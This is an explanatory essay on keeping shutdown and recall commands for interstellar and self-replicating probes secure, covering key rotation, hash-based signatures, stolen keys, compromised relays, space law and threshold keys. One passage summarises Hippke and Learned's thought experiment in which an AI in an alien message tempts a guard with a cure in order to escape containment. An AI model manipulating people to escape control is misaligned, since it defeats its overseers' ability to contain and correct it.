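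For example, if version 1 of the key list requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs signatures from at least two of the old keys and three of the new ones. The old signatures show that home approved the change, and the new signatures show that someone holds the new keys.

Home can replace keys in this way without hearing from the probe, as long as it keeps every old list and sends the whole series. A probe that has missed several replacements can then work through them in order. Foundries.io's *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a manual for one commercial system, tells customers to replace the root key at least once a year. At that rate, a probe out of contact for 1,000 years would need 1,000 lists. If each list were 80 kilobytes, the 1-megawatt telescope described earlier could send them all to Proxima in about nine hours.

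A probe that has been silent for a long time needs to check the expiry date last. It can no longer use an expired list to approve updates, but it can still use one to verify the list's replacement. If it couldn't, a probe that missed a single replacement before its list expired would never accept another command. The drawback is that an old root key stays dangerous for as long as any probe still trusts it, even if home stopped using it centuries ago.

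### How long keys stay secure

Many public keys depend on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. An RSA key, for example, contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the two primes can sign in the owner's name. In 1994, a team of volunteers factored a 129-digit product, a task that one of RSA's inventors had estimated in 1977 would take 40 quadrillion years.

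On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit public challenge number. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), which lists the larger of the two factors, notes that the previous record had stood since February 2020. Lu announced the result by posting a factor on X, so anyone could check it by division. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes both excitement and confusion about how Lu did it. The method matters for a probe because a new mathematical idea can weaken keys suddenly, whereas faster computers weaken them fairly predictably.

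RSA-260 is 862 bits long, much shorter than the keys that protect websites. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that its security level is 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2⁷⁴ keys of an ordinary cipher. A 2,048-bit RSA key has a security level of about 112 bits, so it is roughly 270 billion times as hard to break with today's computers, though a large quantum computer could break either.

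People also keep trusting keys after they have become weak. Cosmic (2026) reports that a researcher factored the RSA keys of a 1990s certificate authority, an organisation that vouched for other people's public keys. Any forgotten device that still trusted those keys would now accept a forgery. A probe launched in the 1990s at a tenth of the speed of light would still be on its way to Proxima.

Newer schemes can fail much faster. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The model found a hidden symmetry in the lattice, or grid of points, on which HAWK is based.

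The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the original strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29, 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Withdrawing it was easy because nobody was using it yet.

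A probe's builders could protect it from an attack like this by choosing much larger keys than they needed. Larger keys would not have helped with SIKE, another scheme in an earlier NIST competition, which researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic reports that within a year, language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. The slow pace of past codebreaking may therefore be a poor guide to the next century, let alone the next thousand years.

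An attacker would have to find a shortcut, because trying every key would take too much energy or time. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Even if each try used only the least energy that physics requires to erase one bit at the temperature of deep space, an ordinary computer would need the lifetime output of about 25 billion Suns. A quantum computer would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps, but at a billion billion steps per second that would still take 10 trillion years.

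So far AES, the cipher in the Goddard standard, has held up well. Claude Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version by a factor of 200 to 800, but that version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. The attacker would also still need the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The Goddard standard uses a stronger form of AES with fourteen rounds. This is encouraging for shared keys, but they are the kind that someone who captures a probe can extract from it.

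### Signatures that may last longer

*Hash-based signatures* avoid most of the mathematics that codebreakers have exploited. In the simplest form, home chooses two secret random numbers for each bit of a message's hash and publishes the hashes of all these numbers. To sign, it reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the corresponding bit is 0 or 1. The probe hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the published hashes.

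To forge a signature, an attacker would have to run the hash function backwards to find a number that produces a given hash. Each set of secret numbers can safely sign only one message, but a tree of hashes can combine a huge number of sets under a single 32-byte public key.

Hash functions have a fairly reassuring record. SHA-1, which dates from 1995, has been unsafe for many purposes since 2017, when researchers produced two different files with the same hash. But nobody has a practical way to find a file that matches a hash chosen in advance, which is the harder task a forger of these signatures would face. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview improved attacks on SHA-1 by a factor of less than ten.

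The drawback of hash-based signatures is their size. The smallest in the US standard take 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common type based on elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break. Over the 1-megawatt link to Proxima, a hash-based signature takes about three seconds to send. Over a defocused beam at one bit per second, it lengthens a stop command from a quarter of an hour to about 17 hours. The extra time seems acceptable for a command that may have to work centuries from now.

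Builders could also require signatures from several unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break them all. Suppose each scheme had a 10 percent chance of failing per century. A single scheme would have a 65 percent chance of failing within 1,000 years, while three independent schemes would have a 28 percent chance of all failing.

Real schemes are not fully independent. The attack on HAWK does not affect other schemes based on lattices, but a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves together, and an AI system that could break one difficult scheme might soon break others. Requiring every signature also makes it easier for home to lock itself out. If home had a 5 percent chance of losing each of three secret keys, it would have a 14 percent chance of losing at least one, and losing even one would make the probe reject everything home sent. Builders could require all three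 signatures for new software but only two for an order to pause, which home can reverse.

### Codes that no computer can break

One kind of authentication code is secure against unlimited computing power. Home and the probe share two secret numbers, a and b, which they use for one command only. For a short command m, written as a number, home attaches the code

code = am + b (mod p)

where p is a publicly known prime number of about 128 bits, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. An eavesdropper who learns the command and its code still knows nothing about a, because for every possible a there is exactly one b that fits. To forge the code for a different command, the eavesdropper would have to guess a, with a chance of about 1 in 10³⁸. Faster computers don't improve the guess. For longer commands, home adds terms with higher powers of a, and the forger's chance grows only in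 proportion to the length.

The two numbers take 32 bytes, so keys for a million commands take 32 megabytes and would last 19,000 years at one command a week. Home has to keep its own copy secret for just as long, and anyone who captures the probe gets all its unused keys. If every probe has its own set, the theft exposes only that probe.

Self-replicating probes have a more fundamental difficulty, because a copy built at another star shares no new secret with home. The parent can pass on some of its own keys, but the supply soon runs out. If each probe divides its keys equally between itself and ten new probes, a million keys shrink to about six per probe after five generations and to none after the sixth. Anyone who captures a parent before it erases the keys it gave away can also forge commands to its copies.

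Home can't replenish the keys by radio, because sending new ones with equally unbreakable encryption would use up a byte of old key for every byte of new key. Home could send a small craft carrying a memory full of keys, but the copy would first need another way to confirm that the craft came from home.

| Method | What the probe stores | Size of code or signature | What would let someone forge commands |
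|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-key code | A 32-byte secret | 16 bytes | Capturing the probe, or breaking the cipher |
| Elliptic-curve signature | A 32-byte public key | 64 bytes | A large quantum computer |
| Hash-based signature | A 32-byte public key | 7,856 bytes or more | A way to run the hash function backwards |
| One-time code | 32 secret bytes per command | 16 bytes | Capturing the probe, or stealing home's copy |

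One-time codes are probably the best way to protect the recall order on a probe that will never copy itself, because a few hundred keys would be enough and no later discovery could weaken the codes. Self-replicating probes need public-key signatures, and hash-based ones look like the safest. Neither method protects against theft of the secret keys held at home.

### Replacing a key before it breaks

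Home can stay ahead of codebreakers by replacing keys regularly, but each replacement must reach the probe while the old keys are still secure. Suppose a probe trusts version 1 of the root list and misses home's version 2. A century later, someone breaks the keys in version 1 and uses them to sign a different version 2, naming keys of their own. The probe accepts it because the signatures are valid and the version number has gone up by one. If home's version 2 then arrives, the probe rejects it. The Update Framework's designers call safe recovery from the loss of enough root keys "nearly impossible", even on Earth, where someone can reinstall the software by hand.

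If the probe had received home's version 2 first, breaking the old keys would not have helped the attacker. The new keys therefore have to arrive before anyone near the probe can break the old ones. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it in late July. Such a short warning would be useless for a probe at Proxima, since a replacement takes more than four years to get there. Home would have to send new keys to the front of Barlow's exploration, at its halfway point, about 46,000 years before the old ones broke.

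An attacker at home has a harder task, because a forged list travels no faster than a genuine one. If home sends its replacement first and the probe receives it, the forgery arrives too late. Home should still repeat the replacement many times, in case the probe misses the first transmission and receives the forgery instead.

If a whole signature scheme fails, a new key of the same type won't help. The probe needs a program that can check a different type of signature, and it can't safely rely on the broken scheme to authenticate that program. CCSDS keeps its protocol independent of any particular algorithm because it expects some algorithms to weaken. A probe's builders could go further and install several schemes before launch, with a backup public key for each.

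They could also prevent a codebreaker from choosing the next key. Each root list would include the hash of the next public key, and home would keep the key itself unpublished. Someone who broke the current key could forge commands for a while but could not install a key of their own, because its hash would not match. Some digital identity systems already use this technique, known as pre-rotation. It works only if the hash function stays secure and home does not lose the next secret key, which it may have to store unused for centuries.

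Emergencies create one more weakness. Sank notes that several missions switch to a default key in an emergency. On an interstellar probe, a default key in permanent memory would be the oldest key aboard, so codebreakers would have had the most time to work on it. Someone who had broken it would only need to cause an emergency for the probe to accept their forged commands.

Builders could limit the default key to harmless orders, such as pointing the receiver at home and waiting for a message signed with a newer key. An attacker could then delay the probe but not take it over. But if the probe had lost all its newer keys, it would have to rebuild the series from the key it carried at launch. If someone had broken that key, the probe could not tell home's list of keys from a forged one.

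## Hijacking through stolen keys, compromised relays and deceptive messages

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to take over a probe. They could steal the signing key, hide harmful code in an update before home signs it, or capture a second probe that the first relies on. If the probe is intelligent, they might persuade it to cooperate. The cryptography would work as designed in all these cases, so stronger signatures would not help.

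### One command for a whole fleet

Without a command channel, an attacker would have to catch probes one at a time. A recall channel lets whoever controls it stop every probe with a single message, and if the channel also carries updates, they can redirect the whole fleet.

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder attacked Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the trusted management network and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory, and tens of thousands of them dropped off the network. Viasat found no evidence that the intruder had compromised the satellite or the normal process for updating software.

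A factory reset could fully restore the modems, but Viasat still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online quickly. No one can ship a replacement to a probe, so it needs to be able to reset itself without a command.

Builders could limit the damage from a stolen key by dividing a fleet into ten groups, each with its own key. Suppose thieves have a 1 percent chance of stealing each key, independently of the others. With a single key, the builders have a 1 percent chance of losing the whole fleet. With ten keys, they have almost no chance of losing every group, but their chance of losing at least one rises to nearly 10 percent. This seems worthwhile for flyby probes, because the other nine groups can complete the mission. It could be a mistake for self-replicating probes, because a thief who controlled one group could order it to copy itself without limit.

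### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals home's signing key can give any order the key allows, and an insider entitled to use the key can do the same without stealing it. Requiring several people to sign each order makes both theft and betrayal harder, but even a small risk adds up over a long mission. If thieves had a 0.1 percent chance of success each year, they would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 years.

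Attacks on space organisations are already common. Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations by searching Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) adds at least 25 from the first two months of that war, which is probably an undercount.

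Intruders may have come close to commanding an American satellite in 2008. SpaceRef's *2011 Report to Congress* (2011) reproduces an account by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission of four incidents:

| Date | Satellite | Interference | Could the intruder have sent commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 20, 2007 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes or more | Not stated |
| June 20, 2008 | Terra | 2 minutes or more | Yes, but sent none |
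| July 23, 2008 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes or more | No |
| October 22, 2008 | Terra | 9 minutes or more | Yes, but sent none |

*Hacked Satellites?* (Grego, 2011) describes the evidence for hacking as very weak. NASA confirmed only two "suspicious events" involving its Terra satellite, and the affected computers apparently belonged to a commercial operator. The commission had linked the incidents to Chinese military writings, but the head of US Strategic Command said the military could not attribute them to anyone.

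The operators discovered the first Landsat incident only after the second, which came nine months later. If a thief had that much of a head start with a probe, orders from home could not overtake the thief's, which would already be travelling at the speed of light.

Builders can give home time to respond by making the probe wait before it carries out any irreversible order. If home discovers the theft d years after the thief's order leaves, a cancellation reaches a coasting probe d/(1 − β) years after the order does. If discovery took nine months, a probe travelling at 0.2c would have to wait just over 11 months, however far away it was. Home would also need to sign the cancellation with a key the thief had not stolen.

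The wait must be much longer if the thief uses a separate transmitter and operators at home learn of the order only when the probe acknowledges it. If the probe received the order ten years after launch, the acknowledgement would get home in year 12 and the cancellation would reach the probe in year 15. A five-year wait might be acceptable for new software, but it would make an urgent recall useless.

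A probe's renewal timer also has to allow for its operators going silent while they deal with a break-in. The World Economic Forum's *Securing space tech* (2025) reports that Poland's space agency disconnected its network from the internet in March 2025 to contain a breach.

### Ground stations and relays

An intruder at a ground station could delay or block signed orders but could not forge new ones, as long as the probe's operators keep the signing key elsewhere.

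Some satellite equipment lacks this protection. *SatBleed* (Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues, 2026) studied communication modules from three suppliers and found that one supplier's ground stations could leak the keys used to sign commands. The supplier had used the same module on the ground and in orbit, so the ground stations had functions that only a satellite needed. The researchers inferred from public recordings of satellite signals that at least 28 active missions were probably open to takeover, but they did not test this on the satellites.

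Planta and colleagues also warn that malicious software could spread between satellites that have the same module and can communicate with one another. Self-replicating probes would be even more alike, and they would have to communicate to pass on orders.

A captured colony in Barlow's scheme could hide a recall from its descendants. The descendants can protect themselves by asking neighbouring colonies for the latest signed orders, and one honest neighbour is enough to reveal the recall.

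If attackers controlled a random tenth of all colonies, a colony with a parent and three neighbours would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hearing only from hostile ones. The real risk would be higher, because captured colonies are likely to be close together.

Home could also bypass the relays. At full power, the 100-gigawatt launch laser described earlier could cover an area as wide as Saturn's orbit around a star 1,000 light-years away and, assuming an ideal link, still deliver about 3,400 bits per second to a 1-metre mirror. A stop command with a hash-based signature would take about 19 seconds to send. If the density of stars near the Sun holds throughout, about 15 million stars lie within that distance. Sending the command to each of them in turn would take about nine years, which is short compared with the 1,000 years the signal takes to reach the farthest ones.

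None of this protects probes that a captured colony has yet to build. The captor can give them a different public key or no receiver at all. A colony captured before it launches its copies is therefore much more dangerous than one captured afterwards.

A captor can also use a captured probe to send false reports home. If the captor has the key that the probe uses to sign its reports, the false ones will pass any signature check. A false report of signs of intelligent life at the target, for example, might lead home to send a genuine recall. Telescopes at home could expose some false reports, but they are unlikely to reveal whether a distant factory is building more probes than it reports.

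### Updates with a valid signature

An attacker who can alter an update before home signs it doesn't need the key. In 2020, the American software company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in one of its products before the company signed it, so the altered version carried a valid signature. SolarWinds told regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed that version.

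Home could detect this kind of tampering by having several teams build the update independently from the same source code and signing it only if the results match. This would not reveal malicious code that an insider had written into the source, or a flaw in a third-party component. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (Idan, Cohen Galor and colleagues, 2026) scanned 126 public software repositories and found widespread security problems, but did not establish that anyone could exploit them in a particular mission.

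Testing an update on the probe for a trial period protects well against accidental errors but not against malicious code, which can work normally until the trial ends or until the probe reaches its star.

Builders therefore need to limit what each program on the probe can do. In *Trust Without Boundaries*, Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) found few such limits in NASA's core Flight System, which more than 40 of the agency's missions have used. Its programs share memory, and any of them can restart another or change the spacecraft's time. The system also loads programs without checking a signature. The researchers confirmed the weaknesses by running a malicious program in a NASA simulator. On a probe with this design, a malicious camera program could set the spacecraft's clock back and make expired orders valid again.

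In *Space Odyssey*, Willbold, Schloegel and colleagues (2023) analysed the onboard software of three satellites already in orbit and found several security-critical vulnerabilities in each. The researchers rebuilt the systems virtually and showed that they could cut off ground control and take over the satellites, for example to take pictures (Ruhr University Bochum, *Satellite security lags decades behind the state of the art*, 2023). Steering a satellite into a collision would be harder.

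The researchers also surveyed 19 satellite developers. Only a few said they encrypted communications or used authentication, and many assumed satellites were safe because outsiders had no documentation. Secrecy would be poor protection for an interstellar probe, since someone who captured one could study it for centuries.

Planta and colleagues recommend that the device carrying out a command check the signature itself. For example, an engine controller could require a signed order that is valid only once or for a limited time, so that malicious code on the main computer could not fire the engine. But on a self-replicating probe, malicious code that controlled the factory could build copies without this check.

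Removing malicious code is also difficult. None of the modules that Planta and colleagues studied had a fallback that could withstand a deliberate attack, and an intruder could hide in a backup computer that operators believed was switched off. Planta and colleagues call for a separate supervisory system that can restore the spacecraft's software. This system would need to be able to override everything else on board, so an attacker who took it over would control the whole spacecraft.

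### Messages that persuade

An attacker without a key or any authority over an intelligent probe might still change its plans with a false claim or a clever argument.

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) discusses a similar danger for people who receive an extraterrestrial message. They can print a simple image and study it on paper, but a message with complex algorithms or compressed data requires a computer, which may then have to run code from an unknown sender.

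Isolating the computer that runs a message may not be enough. In one example from Hippke and Learned, the message contains an artificial intelligence, and the recipients run it on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI could still tempt a guard by offering a cure for the guard's dying daughter. Hippke and Learned argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in any given period, it will eventually escape, and they conclude that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty.

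The AI is certain to escape eventually only if the experiment continues indefinitely and the chance of escape doesn't shrink towards zero. With a 1 percent chance each year, the AI would have a 63 percent chance of escaping within a century, but only 1 percent if the recipients destroyed it after a year. But it might persuade them not to. Hippke and Learned themselves consider the overall risk very small and strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

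A signature removes much of the danger from messages that claim to come from home, because the probe can reject a forgery without running or interpreting its contents. People who receive a message from extraterrestrials can't do this, because they have no trusted public key for the sender.

But a probe could still be hijacked if someone steals the key that home uses to sign commands, or if its mission requires it to study messages from strangers. Bracewell's proposed probe would listen for radio signals and repeat them, so it couldn't ignore every unsigned message. Its builders could have it process these signals on a separate computer with no access to the engine or command system. This would stop a virus from spreading, but a deceptive message might still mislead an intelligent probe that reads the results.

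An unsigned warning that thieves have stolen home's key and that the probe should ignore further orders would be especially difficult to handle. Home might send it after a real theft, and an attacker might send it to block a genuine recall. The builders should therefore decide in advance how a key can be revoked. For example, the probe could ignore unsigned warnings but stop trusting a key if it receives an order to do so signed with that key. A thief could cut off home by revoking the stolen key, but would lose the use of it as well. The probe would then wait for an order signed with a backup key.

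People at home should be similarly careful with data from a probe that someone may have captured. Hippke and Learned's reasoning suggests that plain text and simple images would be safer than any program they had to run.

### Letting rescuers in

Strict authentication can also keep out people who want to help. NASA launched the International Sun-Earth Explorer-3 (ISEE-3) in 1978 and retired it in 1997. As it approached Earth in 2014, volunteers raised more than $125,000 to take control of it, SpaceNews reported. On May 21, NASA announced an agreement letting their company, Skycorp, try, and NASA shared technical data with them. The volunteers made two-way contact on May 29 and began sending commands, according to Space College's *NASA Statement* (2014).

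The volunteers had NASA's permission, but the spacecraft, built in the 1970s, probably had no way to check for it. Anyone else with the right technical data and a powerful enough transmitter could presumably have commanded the spacecraft too. The open channel was useful in 2014 because the people who used it wanted to revive the mission.

An interstellar probe could easily outlast the institution that holds its keys. Planta and colleagues suggest that satellites could use timers to disable security features in a controlled way after operators lose access. On a probe, such a timer would let a later civilisation take over after a long silence, but an attacker could also jam the probe's communications until the timer ran out and then take over.

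It would be safer for home to give its secret keys to a trusted successor when it retires the mission. If home disappeared before doing so, no one could rescue the probe. For a self-replicating probe, that is a strong reason to set limits on copying before launch instead of relying on a future rescuer to impose them.

### Stop-only commands or full updates

A hijacker can do much more harm through a channel that accepts new software than through one that accepts only stop commands. A middle option would be a channel that accepts only commands that select among behaviours builders install before launch, such as skipping the target or surveying it without building copies.

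| Channel | What home can do | What a thief with the keys can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only | Stop copying or end the mission | Stop every probe |
| Fixed menu | Choose any behaviour installed before launch | Choose the most harmful one |
| Full updates | Repair software and change goals | Do anything the hardware allows, including locking out home |

Barlow's *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* includes full updates but concedes that they make the colonies "more vulnerable to mutations or computer viruses". A virus could spread much faster than a copying error. The descendants of a faulty probe spread at the speed of the exploration front, about 0.9 percent of the speed of light. A virus that colonies accepted as an update could travel between them by laser, about 100 times as fast, and infect colonies that were working properly.

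If home sent a cure a year after the virus, the cure would reach each settled colony about a year after the virus did. But it would fail wherever the virus had already disabled the receiver or replaced home's public key.

A stop-only channel avoids this danger but rules out most corrections. Engineers could not have repaired Voyager 1 through such a channel. Home also could not replace the probe's keys, so the original ones would have to stay secure for the whole mission.

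Even a channel that carries only stop orders would let someone with a stolen key end the mission. If stopping means pausing with the receiver on, operators at home could reverse a false stop with an order to resume. But a thief who could sign that order could also undo a genuine recall, so resuming should require more signatures than stopping.

For a small flyby probe, full updates are probably worth the risk. A software fault could easily ruin the mission, and a hijacker would gain little. A one-gram probe at 0.2c has the energy of about 440 tons of TNT, which is dangerous to a spacecraft or a building but not to a planet.

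The builders of a self-replicating probe could allow updates to its instruments and navigation but let commands only lower the limit on copying, never raise it. A thief with every key could then end the exploration but could not order unlimited copying. However, no one at home could reverse a reduction made by mistake. The limit would also have to be in hardware that no update could change, and every factory would have to build that hardware correctly into the next generation.

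## Who holds the power to shut probes down

Anyone with enough of a probe's command keys can shut it down, whether or not they have the right to. Intelsat, by contrast, owned the Galaxy 15 satellite and had the right to switch it off, but for eight months in 2010 it could not. Builders can decide before launch who will be able to command a probe by choosing whose keys it will accept. The right to command it is harder to settle in advance, because laws, governments and owners may change during the flight.

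### Treaty duties and radio rules

The main source of space law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, formally the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. It has no special rules for interstellar probes, but it applies everywhere in outer space. Three of its articles matter most for recall:

- **Article VI:** States are responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company needs "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state.
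- **Article VII:** A state that launches an object, procures its launch or provides the launch site is liable for damage the object does to other parties to the treaty.
- **Article VIII:** The state that registers an object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space, and the object's owner still owns it wherever it goes.

The right to recall a probe therefore belongs first to the state that registered it, even if a company built the probe and holds its command keys. But the treaty does not require probes to be recallable, so a state could have full legal control over a probe that has no receiver to pick up its commands.

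More than one state may have an interest in stopping a probe. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, considers a company that incorporates in one country and launches from another. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the first country has to supervise the company (Article VI), and the second is liable for damage (Article VII). But liability is a weak reason to recall an interstellar probe, because it covers only damage to other parties to the treaty, not to the inhabitants of another star system.

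The law is even less clear about copies. Article VIII protects the ownership of objects "constructed on a celestial body", which might include a copy that a probe builds from local ore. But the article gives jurisdiction to the state that registered the object, and a copy built at another star would be unregistered unless a state added it to its register.

The closest thing to a compulsory off switch is a radio rule from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio. Rule 22.1 in ITU's *Article 22 Space services* requires satellites and other space stations to carry devices that let operators stop their transmissions immediately by remote command. ITU's *Cessation of emissions* (2003) warned governments that designers might not be building this in systematically. The International Amateur Radio Union (IARU, 2019) adds that good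 engineering practice requires the shut-off to work independently of all other systems. On the satellite Galaxy 15, the fault that blocked ordinary commands also blocked the order to stop transmitting.

The American version of the rule, *Cessation of emissions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also allows a timer or a limited battery life. That suits an interstellar probe better, since an "immediate" command takes more than four years to reach Proxima. But both rules cover only radio transmissions. A self-replicating probe could stop transmitting to comply and keep building copies, and people on Earth would then know less about it than before.

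### What a state could control among the stars

Haqq-Misra finds it unclear what the Outer Space Treaty's "continuing supervision" would mean for a long mission, even one to Mars. An interstellar company might use technology that few state agencies have, and the signal delay may require some decisions to be made on board. The treaty also lets states inspect one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but Article XII refers to visits, which would not be feasible at Proxima.

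A world authority could in principle hold the recall keys for every probe. Haqq-Misra doubts that the major spacefaring states would accept one, or that enough of them would join a new space treaty for it to matter. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put lunar resources under an international regime, but no state able to launch spacecraft joined it. The United States and several other countries stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention partly because it gave a new international body power over the seabed.

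Haqq-Misra calls this a working hypothesis, and it rests on only a few disputes, which were largely about sharing resources. States have accepted international inspectors where they feared nuclear weapons, and they might fear self-replicating probes as much. Still, the keys seem most likely to stay with the launching states, or with groups of states that choose to share them.

States can also leave the treaty or ignore it. Under Article XVI, a withdrawal takes effect one year after notice. If a government gave notice on the day it launched a probe to Proxima at 0.2c, the treaty would bind it for only the first year of the 21-year flight.

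### Rockets that decide for themselves

Remote termination is well tested in rocket launches. For decades, American range safety officers tracked each rocket from the ground. If it veered off course, a flight control officer had both the power and the right to destroy it by sending a coded radio signal that first armed and then fired explosives on board. Colonel Pat Youngson, a Space Force safety chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* that the officers "would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket".

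On February 19, 2017, a Falcon 9 rocket relied for the first time on an onboard system as its main means of destruction, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. Vandenberg Space Force Base's safety chief explains in the base's *New automated system ensures launch safety* that the ground transmitters cannot destroy a rocket on such a flight. An officer therefore no longer has the job of destroying the rocket.

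The reasons for the change were mostly practical. In *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, Herman cites ageing equipment and fewer staff for a growing number of launches. Raub explains in *New flight termination system improves launch tempo* that ground stations also need a clear line of sight and time for maintenance. According to NASA's 2019 presentation *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, removing the human officer saves three to five seconds, so rockets can safely fly closer to their limits. A rocket moving at 2 kilometres per second covers 6 to 10 kilometres in that time. The case for onboard decisions is much stronger on an interstellar probe, which would wait years for an answer rather than seconds.

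Range safety officials set the rules before the flight. Simpson, in *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, describes the types that a NASA prototype used:

| Rule | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A value such as speed passes a set limit |
| Boundary | The rocket, or the point where it would now fall, leaves its corridor or enters a forbidden zone |
| Gate | The rocket or its projected impact point crosses a line, or falls behind or gets ahead of a moving one |
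| Green time | The rocket has gone too long without valid tracking data to be sure of flying safely |

Officials can make one rule depend on another, and breaking a rule doesn't necessarily destroy the rocket. Several processors check the rules separately and vote. If the vote is tied, the system fires the explosives, presumably because losing a working rocket is better than letting a faulty one reach a town.

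In March 2007, engineers tested the prototype on a Falcon 1 with a rule that a normal flight would break. Both processors issued the destruct commands when the projected impact point entered a forbidden zone, and withdrew them when it left. The rocket flew on because this was only a trial. Faulty satellite-navigation data also made one processor register the first stage's burnout too early, which shows how much a system that decides alone depends on its sensors.

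Software on board the rocket can now destroy it, but authority over that decision remains with the officials who set the rules. People still decide whether to launch, and the US government owns the software. A state could supervise an interstellar probe in much the same way, by approving the rules for shutting it down before it launches.

Rules for a probe would be far harder to write than a rocket's, because they might have to work for centuries around a star nobody has visited. A rocket's rules have to work only for minutes above a well-mapped planet, and even so Simpson wrote that the system had to "emulate a Range Safety officer's mind", for which no adequate requirements existed. A probe's builders would probably still want people at home to be able to override the rules.

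### Nine holders, five signatures

Home can divide the power to shut probes down with a *threshold key*, which splits signing power among several holders so that a set number must act together. In the simplest version, each holder has a separate key and the probe counts valid signatures. Five hash-based signatures would take about 17 seconds to transmit to Proxima over the 1-megawatt link described earlier.

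Another method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a single secret key. To let any five of nine holders recover a secret number s, home chooses four random numbers and forms the curve

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ (mod p)

where p is a large prime. Holder 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on. Any five of these values determine the curve, and therefore s, but four reveal nothing about s. Newer schemes let the holders sign jointly without ever putting the whole key in one place.

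With a split key, home can replace a holder without telling the probe. Home draws a new curve through the same secret, s, and gives out new shares. But five former holders who kept their old shares could still recover s. To prevent this, home has to send the probe a new public key.

Suppose each of nine holders has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt at some point in the mission, independently of the others. The chance that at least five are corrupt is

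Σ C(9, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁹⁻ⁱ, for i = 5 to 9

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of nine. This comes to about 0.09 percent, compared with 10 percent if one person held the only key. Now suppose each key has a 30 percent chance of being lost. Home can no longer recall the probe if five or more are gone, and the same formula with 0.3 and 0.7 gives a chance of about 10 percent.

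| Signatures required, out of nine | Chance that corrupt holders can misuse the power | Chance that home loses the power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 54% |

Raising the threshold makes misuse less likely but increases the risk that home loses the power to shut probes down. Home can reduce that second risk by checking the keys regularly and replacing lost ones. If the 30 percent risk is spread evenly over a century and home replaces missing keys every year, it loses the power only if five keys disappear within the same year. The chance of that happening during the century is less than one in 100 million.

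These figures assume the holders fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a single event that compromises all nine, such as a coup or a flaw in the device they all use to sign. The chance of misuse with five signatures then rises from 0.09 percent to about 1.1 percent. Requiring seven signatures lowers it only to 1 percent, because the shared event accounts for almost all the risk. A war that destroyed most of the keys in one year would also defeat the yearly checks. Choosing holders who are unlikely to fail together therefore matters more than the exact number of signatures required.

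### The internet's root key

The internet already has a master key with divided custody, called the root key. The Domain Name System translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and a chain of signatures that starts with the root key protects its records from forgery. Computers around the world store the public half of the root key, much as a probe would store the public half of home's key.

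IANA, which manages the root of the system, keeps the secret half in two secure facilities. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to take part in activating the secret half. If the equipment fails, five of seven other people can recover the key that protects the backups. All of them must come from separate organisations that do not run the system, and the backup holders must prove every year that they still have their shares.

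The officers also need other people to open the room and the safes. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), using the key takes at least seven people in four roles. IANA puts the chance of finding a group willing to collude at less than one in a million if 5 percent of these people are dishonest. At that rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4 percent, so most of the protection comes from the other four people. If those four had the same employer, a single order from that employer could compromise them all.

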